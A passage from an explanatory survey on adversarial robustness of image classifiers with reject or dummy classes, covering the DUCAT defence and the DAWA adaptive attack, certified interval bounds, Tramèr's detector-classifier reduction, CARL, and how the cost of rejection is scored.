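The basic attack starts from a random point within the perturbation limit and takes up to 100 progressively smaller steps. It uses momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of the last one. It stops early only if the final label is wrong. A longer version with 1,000 steps also targets specific wrong classes, raising the scores of each target class and its dummy class together.

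When Yu and colleagues varied c, moderate values worked best. For PGD-AT with DUCAT, the best value was 10^0.3, or about 2. A value of 100, which almost restores the abrupt switch, weakened the attack.

### What DAWA did to the reported robustness

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues reported tests on three versions of DUCAT, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

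| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner's loss, 100 steps | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with DUCAT | 62.71 | 73.03 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART with DUCAT | 57.81 | 58.23 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Cons-AT with DUCAT | 63.80 | 74.90 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |

On PGD-AT with DUCAT, DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in its full run. More steps with the ordinary objectives did not make up for aiming at the wrong target.

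Carlini and Wagner's loss gave the weakest attack in every row, although they had warned that a poorly chosen objective can make a defence look strong. The loss was probably weak because it compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class. When that other class is the true class's dummy, the attack only pushes the prediction towards the dummy, which is harmless because the dummy is mapped back to the true class. Cross-entropy, by contrast, also raises the scores of classes that are actually wrong.

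The fall was much smaller for MART, about 10 points, compared with 29 for PGD-AT and 26 for Cons-AT. Attacks on MART may push fewer images into the dummy classes. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner loss gave almost the same result on MART, but differed by more than 10 points on the other two versions. Counting the attacked images that are classified as the true class's dummy would test this explanation.

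For every attack on PGD-AT with DUCAT on CIFAR-10, the figure in the caption of the paper's opening chart differs from the one in the main results table, and the paper does not explain why.

| Source of the figures | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's loss | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results table | 62.71 | 73.03 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| Chart caption | 60.64 | 71.72 | 56.80 | 35.60 | 26.42 |

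The PGD and AutoAttack figures in the main table match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place, and Wang and colleagues averaged theirs over three training runs. Yu and colleagues may have copied these averages and run DAWA on only one of the networks, while the figures in the caption may come from a different network or an earlier version of the attack. The figure of 29.52 per cent may therefore not be accurate to two decimal places. The main finding holds either way, because the fall from AutoAttack to the longer version of DAWA is 29 points in the table and 30 in the caption.

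### Are networks with dummy classes still more robust than networks without them?

The 29-point fall would matter less if DUCAT still beat the training methods it builds on. Wang and colleagues tested those methods without dummy classes, using the same network design and perturbation limit. The table combines their percentages with those of Yu and colleagues. The last column uses the 1,000-step version of DAWA.

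| Images | Training method | No attack, without DUCAT | No attack, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 82.92 | 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.93 | 80.65 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cons-AT | 83.42 | 89.51 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 56.56 | 70.71 | 25.02 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
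| CIFAR-100 | MART | 49.83 | 56.73 | 25.00 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cons-AT | 58.53 | 72.29 | 25.39 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

In all six cases, the network with dummy classes is less robust than the one without. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 17 points for PGD-AT, 7 for MART and 16 for Cons-AT. Even the 35.60 per cent given in the caption for the shorter DAWA attack is 11 points below plain PGD-AT.

This comparison uses DAWA on the networks with dummy classes and AutoAttack on the plain networks, which have no dummy logit to attack. Yu and colleagues did not retest the plain networks with an attack similar to DAWA. They say that the loss DAWA builds on performs comparably to AutoAttack on plain networks, so a retest would probably not close the 17-point gap.

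DUCAT does improve accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 14 points on CIFAR-100. But under DAWA it reduces robustness, whereas Wang and colleagues had claimed that it raises both. MART gained the least accuracy on both datasets and also lost the least robustness.

Yu and colleagues reported no DAWA results for DUCAT with TRADES or on the larger WideResNet-28-10. Even under AutoAttack, adding DUCAT to TRADES had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 47.62 to 48.17 per cent, and it had lowered ordinary accuracy from 79.67 to 77.74 per cent. On WideResNet-28-10, Wang and colleagues had measured 58.77 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack for PGD-AT with DUCAT.

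### Can the defender keep the pairing secret?

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data, and can see that the network has 2K outputs, but does not know how the system converts dummy labels. They argue that the conversion happens outside the network, and that the defender can shuffle the dummy classes so that K + k is no longer the partner of k. The attacker would then have to work out the pairs by querying the system.

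An attacker who has the parameters could work out which dummy class belongs to which real class without much effort. They can find an image that the network assigns to a particular dummy class, submit it to the system and read the label that comes back. Each query identifies one pair, so ten would be enough for CIFAR-10. The attacker may not need any queries, because DUCAT trains the network to give the correct dummy class 25 per cent of the probability on unaltered images. The second-highest output on a few clear photographs of dogs should therefore be the dummy class for "dog".

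Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, measured how much knowing the conversion helps an attacker. Their defence, DBAT, also gives each known class a partner class for altered images, and it outputs the known class whose pair contains the highest single probability. They too call an attacker with live access to the conversion the least realistic kind, but they used that attacker for their main results. They also tested an attacker who ignores the conversion and one who knows it exists but has to guess its form. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

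| Defence and attacker's knowledge | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAT, parameters only | 50.31 | 23.16 | 56.60 |
| DBAT, parameters and a guess at the conversion | 47.82 | 20.87 | 48.58 |
| DBAT, parameters and the actual conversion | 40.08 | 18.17 | 40.49 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.52 | 24.12 | 45.25 |

On house numbers, DBAT appears 11 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training when the attacker ignores the conversion, but is 5 points less robust when the attacker uses it. AutoAttack produced both results, so it can test paired classes fairly if the evaluator applies it to the K converted outputs instead of the 2K raw ones.

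Levi and Kontorovich aimed to keep accuracy on unaltered images high and did not claim the best robustness. On CIFAR-10, DBAT reached 95.01 per cent on these images, compared with 85.10 for ordinary adversarial training. Giving altered images eight times the usual weight in training lowered DBAT's accuracy to 92.56 per cent but raised its robust accuracy from 40.08 to 45.91. An owner who cares more about everyday accuracy than about attacks might reasonably accept that balance. However, Yu and colleagues did not test DBAT, and their smooth weighting might lower its figures further.

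### DUCAT's own adaptive tests

Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to get around the dummy classes, using a ten-step targeted attack that aimed each image at one randomly chosen class. Averaged over the four training methods with DUCAT, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.54 per cent when the targets were known classes and 72.45 per cent when they were dummy classes. An untargeted attack with the same number of steps lowered it to 60.75 per cent. They concluded that untargeted attacks are the greater danger and that their main results already cover the worst case.

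Choosing the target class at random makes the test weak, because an attacker would choose the easiest target. An image of a cat, for example, may be easy to turn into a dog but hard to turn into an aeroplane. A stronger test would try all nine wrong classes and count the defence as beaten if any of them worked. Comparing the random-target results with those from networks without dummy classes also gave an early warning.

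| Training method | Untargeted, without DUCAT | Untargeted, with DUCAT | Random known target, without DUCAT | Random known target, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.81 | 65.10 | 73.02 | 70.23 |
| TRADES | 52.14 | 52.66 | 72.68 | 73.63 |
| MART | 53.61 | 58.42 | 70.48 | 73.87 |
| Cons-AT | 53.20 | 66.83 | 74.26 | 72.41 |

For PGD-AT and Cons-AT, DUCAT led by more than 13 points but fell slightly behind once the attack had to aim at a wrong class. These two methods also lost the most under DAWA.

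Wang and colleagues also raised the perturbation limit to 32/255. Under AutoAttack, PGD-AT's robust accuracy was then 0.39 per cent without DUCAT and 6.74 per cent with it. They took this as a sign that the defence generalises to stronger attacks, but an attack that keeps ending in the true class's dummy would produce the same pattern.

As of October 2026, Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no one appears to have independently replicated DAWA's figures. The code for DUCAT is public, so another group could run AutoAttack on its converted outputs, as Levi and Kontorovich did for DBAT. That test would show how much of the 29-point fall comes from using the correct stopping rule and how much from DAWA's weighting.

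## What can be proved, and when does rejection count as success?

For some images, researchers can prove that no change within a stated limit will produce a wrong known label. A stronger attack can't overturn such a proof, whereas DAWA did overturn the figures for DUCAT. But the proofs for classifiers with an extra class count rejection as a success, sometimes even when nobody has altered the image. Another proof shows that if rejection brought a large gain, classifiers that never reject could achieve a similar one, provided computing time did not matter.

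### Bounding every attack at once

PGD follows one path through the possible changes to an image. Interval bound propagation covers all of them together. It gives each pixel a range, from ε below its value to ε above, and works out the range of every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the logits. If a layer has weights W and constants b, and its inputs have ranges with midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs have ranges with

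$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then sets any negative end of a range to zero.

In the earlier example on a line, the logits are z_A = −x, z_B = x and z_R = 1. If an input x = 3 from class B can be moved by at most 3.5, it stays between −0.5 and 6.5, so A's logit stays between −6.5 and 0.5. B's logit can fall to −0.5, where A's is higher, so comparing A with B does not rule out the label A. But the extra class's logit is always 1, which is above A's maximum, and this proves that no attack within the limit can produce the label A.

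The ranges always contain the true values, but they may be too wide, because the method treats units as if they varied independently. If two units both output x, and x lies between 1 and 3, their difference is always 0, but the interval method gives a range from −2 to 2. The excess width grows from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists.

### What the certificate covers

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter combined these bounds with an extra class in 2021. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe the method and extend it. If y is the true class and a is the extra class, a test image x passes when

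$$\max\big(z_y(x'),\, z_a(x')\big) \ge z_k(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ and every wrong known class } k$$

The certificate rules out evasion of the extra class for that image and limit. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any version of the image correctly, and an attacker may be able to make the classifier falsely reject every image that passes. The certificate also starts from valid images, so it doesn't prevent the classifier from falsely accepting a billboard.

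A wrong class cannot win if, for every allowed change to the image, either the true class or the extra class has a higher logit. It doesn't have to be the same one each time. Suppose an attacker changes an image by an amount t between 0 and 4, and the true class leads a wrong class by 3 − t while the extra class leads it by t − 1. One of these leads is always at least 1, but checking them separately would miss this because each falls to −1 at one end of the range. The method instead takes a weighted average of the two leads, which can never exceed the larger one. With equal weights the average here is always 1, which proves that the wrong class never wins.

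Training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary loss on unaltered images, and the second is the worst-case loss on altered images with their true labels. The third is the worst-case value of the smaller of two losses, one for the true class and one for the extra class, so either answer keeps it low. Because the exact worst cases would take too long to compute, training uses interval bounds instead.

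### Why use several extra classes?

Baharlouei and colleagues, who include two of the original method's three designers, argue that one extra class may not cover all the adversarial examples around an image. In their toy example, inputs lie on a line. A third are valid and cluster around 0, and the rest are adversarial, split evenly between clusters around −10 and 10. Each logit is a linear function of the input.

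With one extra class, such a classifier can only reject everything on one side of a threshold. The paper gives the best threshold as 5, with an error of about 0.34. Rejecting every input would do slightly better, with an error of 0.333, because it would misclassify only the valid third of inputs. With two extra classes whose logits are x and −x, and a constant logit of 5 for the valid class, the classifier can reject inputs on both sides. The paper reports an error below 0.1 for this case, and its formula gives about 0.005.

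The improvement in this example depends on the logits being straight lines. The single extra logit 2|x| − 6 from the earlier example also rejects both sides, because it bends at 0. It equals the larger of 2x − 6 and −2x − 6, so it rejects the same inputs as those two logits would as separate classes. A deep network can produce such bends by itself, and an added layer can always merge several extra classes into one.

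But that layer also loosens the interval bounds. In a small demonstration, the bounds verified 14 points through one of two extra classes and failed on 13 others. For an equivalent network with one more layer and only one extra class, they verified 8 points through that class and failed on 21.

Adding classes can also make performance worse. In the toy example, training can get stuck with two extra classes that both reject only the right-hand side, because no small adjustment lowers the error. In tests with a shallow network on CIFAR-10, performance improved with up to four extra classes, but ten did worse than one. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore penalise the network when an extra class contributes too little to the certificates. With this penalty, ten extra classes did nearly as well as the best number of classes without it.

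The table shows their results for a deeper network on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Standard error is the share of unaltered images that do not receive the correct label. Verified error is the share of images without a certificate. β-CROWN is slower but gives tighter bounds, because it considers the cases where an uncertain ReLU is on or off separately.

| Limit | Extra classes | Verification | Standard error | Verified error |
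|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | None | Interval bounds | 50.51 | 68.44 |
| 8/255 | One | Interval bounds | 55.60 | 63.63 |
| 8/255 | Several | Interval bounds | 56.72 | 61.45 |
| 8/255 | Several | β-CROWN | 56.72 | 57.55 |
| 16/255 | None | Interval bounds | 68.97 | 78.12 |
| 16/255 | One | Interval bounds | 66.37 | 67.92 |
| 16/255 | Several | Interval bounds | 66.25 | 64.57 |
| 16/255 | Several | β-CROWN | 66.25 | 62.81 |

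Extra classes lower the verified error at both limits. But every network here fails on about half or more of the unaltered photographs, compared with about 5 per cent for an ordinary network.

### How can the verified error be lower than the standard error?

With several extra classes and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the interval method gives a verified error of 64.57 per cent, below the 66.25 per cent standard error on unaltered images. This would be impossible if success were defined the same way for both, because an attacker can always leave the image unaltered.

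An unaltered image that the classifier rejects counts towards the standard error, because it has not received its correct label. But the certificate allows the extra class at every point within the limit, including the original image. An image therefore fails the standard test but passes the robust one if the classifier rejects it and all its altered versions within the limit.

The classifier labels 33.75 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, but 35.43 per cent pass verification, so at least 1.68 per cent pass even though the classifier rejects the unaltered image. With β-CROWN the minimum is 3.44 per cent. The true share may be much larger, because some correctly labelled images fail verification. Since verification counts rejection as success, a classifier that rejected every image would have a verified error of zero.

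The paper also reports two results at 8/255 that seem to conflict. The β-CROWN verified error of 57.55 per cent means that no attack can succeed on more than 57.55 per cent of images, yet PGD succeeded on 60.29 per cent. The standard errors in the two tables differ slightly, at 56.72 and 56.44 per cent, so the figures may come from different networks. The PGD test may also count some rejections as successful attacks. The paper confirms neither explanation, so the β-CROWN figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

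### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) uses a stricter definition in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A classifier with a reject option is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error.

Tramèr proved that anyone with such a classifier can build a second one, g, that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, g works as follows:

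1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a known label, output it.
2. If f rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that f accepts, and output the label that f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that f is robust on x at distance ε, that the correct label is y, and that x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. If f accepts x̂, the label must be y. If f rejects x̂, the search will find something, because f accepts x itself and x is within ε/2 of x̂. Call the input it finds x′. By the triangle inequality,

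$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So x′ is within ε of x, and since f accepts x′, f must label it y. In every case g outputs y. The robust error of g at ε/2 is therefore no higher than that of f at ε, and g's error on unaltered images is no higher than f's.

On the line, suppose z_R = 2, so that the classifier rejects everything between −2 and 2. The input x = 3 must move by more than 5 to be labelled A, so f is robust there at a distance of 4.9. If an attacker moves x by 2.45, to 0.55, then f rejects it. g then searches up to 2.45 in both directions from 0.55. The only accepted inputs it finds are from 2 upwards, all labelled B, because the nearest input labelled A is 2.55 away. g therefore outputs B.

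Tramèr also proved the reverse. One can turn an ordinary classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. The detector's error on unaltered images can be as high as the original classifier's robust error. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, apart from a factor of two in the distance and the computing time for the searches. These searches are impractical for a deep network.

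### What a large claimed gain would mean

Suppose a paper reports 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a defence with a reject option. If the result is correct, the first construction gives a slow classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best ordinary classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent at 4/255. The result would therefore also imply a major advance in ordinary classification.

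This is almost as surprising even though the construction is slow, because it needs no more training data than the detector, and nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into much better robustness. Adversarial training can already reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising from limited data.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. One of the 12 was Grosse and colleagues' extra class, whose results on digits implied at least 98 per cent robust accuracy at a limit of 0.25, compared with 94 per cent for the best classifier. The gap is only four points, but Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same defence succeeded every time, so a claim can be completely wrong even when it looks only slightly too good.

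Another detector was claimed to score at least 74 per cent on digits under a perturbation limit larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often swap one real digit for another. Tramèr attributes such claims mainly to weak testing, since most of the detectors had been tried only against fixed attacks.

The argument is weaker for certified results, because spending more computing time on brute-force checking could produce better certificates. Even so, the certified figures that Tramèr compared are close to what the theorems predict. A certified classifier reached 39 per cent at 4/255 and 33 per cent at 8/255. The method of Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter reached 37 and 32 per cent at twice those perturbation sizes, 8/255 and 16/255. The later network with several extra classes appears to do better at 16/255,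 with 35 to 37 per cent verified. Under Tramèr's definition, however, its score cannot exceed its standard accuracy of 33.75 per cent.

The reduction starts from valid images, so it sets no limit on how well an extra class can reject outliers. It also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the size of a sticker on a stop sign does not satisfy it.

### The price of rejecting more

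Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that enlarging the rejected region involves a trade-off between nominal error and adversarial error when the boundary between two known classes stays fixed. Nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects, and adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it accepts with the wrong label.

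Enlarging the rejected region raises nominal error by the share of unaltered inputs that were classified correctly and are now rejected, and lowers adversarial error by the share of altered inputs that were misclassified and are now rejected. This is the shrinking-region argument in terms of probabilities, and it holds for any attack and any way of choosing the region.

According to the theorem, both changes are strict, but this requires inputs of both kinds in the added region. For example, if no valid input exceeds 50, rejecting everything above 50 rejects no valid inputs. The theorem also does not cover joint retraining, which might reduce both errors.

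Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, put numbers on the trade-off for a simple rule that rejects every input within a distance γ of a decision boundary. Let F(γ) be the share of unaltered inputs that are less than γ from the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Then

$$\text{nominal error} = F(\gamma), \qquad \text{adversarial error} \le F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$$

The second part holds because an attacker has to carry the input across the boundary and then a further γ beyond it.

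Suppose again that classes A and B are normally distributed around −3 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the boundary is at 0, and the attacker can move any input by 3. The last column of the table uses Tramèr's definition, which counts an input as an error if the classifier fails on it before or after the attack.

| γ | Nominal error | Adversarial error | Tramèr's robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
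| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

Judged by adversarial error alone, a wider band is always better. Tramèr's measure is lowest, at 6.7 per cent, when γ = 1.5, half the attacker's limit. The original classifier, without rejection, has the same error against an attacker who can move inputs by 1.5, which matches the factor of two from the reduction.

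### Learning the rejected region

Rejecting by distance is slow for a network, because finding the distance to the boundary means running an attack on every input. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore trained an extra class together with the known ones, in a method called CARL. One version of its loss on an altered image is

$$-\log\big(p_y(x') + p_a(x')\big)$$

which is low whenever the true class and the extra class share most of the probability. A weight λ sets how much this matters compared with the loss on unaltered images. The other version multiplies the separate losses for the two classes, so that either one can bring the product down.

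Good adversarial examples for training were hard to find. Maximizing this loss directly gave poor gradients, so the training attack used the logit-based objective for evasion instead. The attack also sometimes stepped over a narrow gap between the correct and rejected regions, so its step size decreased over time.

The table gives results in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. In the last column, an attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts the altered image and gives it the wrong label.

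| Method | Correct, no attack | Rejected, no attack | Mislabelled, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule, γ = 0 | 77.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Distance rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Distance rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, summed probabilities, λ = 2 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 20.1 |
| CARL, multiplied losses, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

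CARL's advantage on these photographs is small. The version in the last row correctly labels 3 percentage points more of the unaltered images than the distance rule with γ = 8/255, and attacks succeed about equally often against both. Both reject nearly half of the unaltered images. On digits, Laidlaw and Feizi report that CARL more than halved the attack success rate at the same nominal error.

The true success rates against CARL are probably higher. Six attacks on the version in the last row each succeeded on between 4.1 and 9.0 per cent of images, but together they succeeded on 12.1 per cent. Each attack therefore missed images on which another succeeded, and a stronger attack might succeed on more.

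One useful side effect of CARL is that the version in the last row rejected every image of pure noise, although its training included no outliers.

### Unlimited distance in a random direction

The results so far concern attackers who can move an input a limited distance in any direction. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) instead studies an attacker who can move an image's features, the values in the network's last hidden layer, by any amount, but only along randomly chosen directions. This threat model is meant to reflect how small changes to pixels can cause large changes in these features.

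Without a reject option, every classifier has at least one class for which this attacker succeeds on almost any input with a probability of nearly one half or more. The proof uses a ball around the data that is so large that any typical input lies close to its centre relative to its radius. The known classes have to divide the whole ball among themselves, so at least one of them fills no more than half of it. A random point in the ball therefore lies outside that class at least about half the time, and the attacker can reach such a point by moving the input far enough towards it.

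With a reject option, a simple rule can succeed. The classifier finds the nearest training example, outputs its label if the distance is below a threshold τ, and rejects the input otherwise. If there are m training examples, the nearest one from a wrong class is at distance r, and the attacker can move in n₃ of the n₂ feature dimensions, the chance of a successful attack is at most

$$m\left(\frac{C\tau}{r\sqrt{1 - n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2 - n_3}$$

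where C is a constant. The power in the formula reflects how hard it is to hit a small target by chance in many dimensions. If τ is a tenth of r, a random line through the input passes within τ of a given wrong example 6.4 per cent of the time in two dimensions, but only 0.5 per cent in three.

The guarantee needs τ to be much smaller than r, so the classes must be well separated. To keep false rejections rare, most of each class must also lie in dense clusters, so that a typical valid input has a training example within τ.

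Real features only partly meet these conditions. Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and one random direction. The attack always succeeded against a linear classifier on the same features. It succeeded against the nearest-example rule 60.5 per cent of the time when the features were learned from labelled images and τ = 3. They then discarded training examples that lay within a distance of 3 of an example from another class. This lowered the attack's success rate to 2.8 per cent, but the rule then rejected 10.6 per cent of unaltered images.

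The benefit comes from enclosing each known class in a limited region, which a reject option alone does not guarantee. Balcan and colleagues point out that if a linear classifier rejects only inputs near its boundary, an attacker can move an input past the rejected band.

Assuming a random direction also makes the defender's task easier. The theorem does not cover an attacker who chooses the direction by following gradients, as Rozsa and colleagues did against OpenMax.

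### How much should a rejection cost?

The definitions in these papers treat the rejection of valid inputs differently.

| Scoring rule | Rejecting an unaltered valid input | Rejecting an altered valid input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robust accuracy | Error | Error |
| Verified error in Baharlouei and colleagues | Success | Success |
| Robust error in Tramèr | Error | Success |
| Weighted objective in Balcan and colleagues | Fixed charge | No charge |
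| Stratified rejection | Highest charge | Charge that falls as the alteration grows |

Balcan and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising the adversarial error plus a constant c times the share of unaltered inputs rejected. With c = 0.5, rejecting one more percentage point of unaltered inputs reduces this total only if the adversarial error falls by more than half a point.

The choice of constant can change the design considerably. In the example with two normal distributions, the best width for the rejected band is approximately

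$$\gamma = 1.5 - \frac{\ln c}{3}$$

With c = 1, the band extends 1.5 to either side of the boundary, and the classifier rejects 6.7 per cent of unaltered inputs. With c = 0.1, the band extends 2.27 and the classifier rejects 23 per cent. As c approaches zero, the band widens until it covers everything. A published robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the false rejection rate on unaltered inputs.

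Under Tramèr's rule, rejecting an unaltered stop sign is an error, but rejecting the same sign after a change of one brightness level is a success, even though rain or camera noise could cause a change that small. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues address this with stratified rejection, which penalizes rejecting slightly altered inputs more than rejecting heavily altered ones.

Suppose the penalty for rejection falls linearly from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 for an input moved by the limit of 3. For x = 3 with z_R = 1, the attacker must move the input by 2 to cause a rejection, so the penalty is 1/3. With z_R = 2, a move of 1 is enough, so the penalty is 2/3. Under Tramèr's rule, the two classifiers are equally good on this input, because both label it correctly when unaltered and neither gives a wrong label within the limit.

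### When is it safe to reject?

How heavily to penalize a rejection depends on what happens after it. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) cites biometric authentication as a case where false rejections are tolerable. A system that identifies people by voice or fingerprint should deny access when a sample is uncertain or unusual, because letting in an impostor is much worse than turning away a legitimate user. The legitimate user can usually try again or prove their identity another way.

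Miller and colleagues also argue that a correct label is sometimes useless. If only the attacker who submitted an altered image receives the answer, a correct label helps nobody else. When a medical system detects tampering, they recommend taking a new scan instead of diagnosing from the altered one. For a car, they suggest slowing down, pulling over and waiting for instructions.

False rejection is dangerous for the road-sign reader with a "not a sign" class. Most objects in that class are billboards and shop logos, which the car has to ignore because it can't pull over for each one. If an attacker pushes a real stop sign into the same class, the car ignores that too and may drive into the junction without stopping. Under both Tramèr's definition and the certificates, this would be a success for the defence. To respond as Miller and colleagues suggest, the system would need separate outputs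 for "not a sign" and "possible attack", and an attacker could then try to get the stop sign classified as "not a sign".
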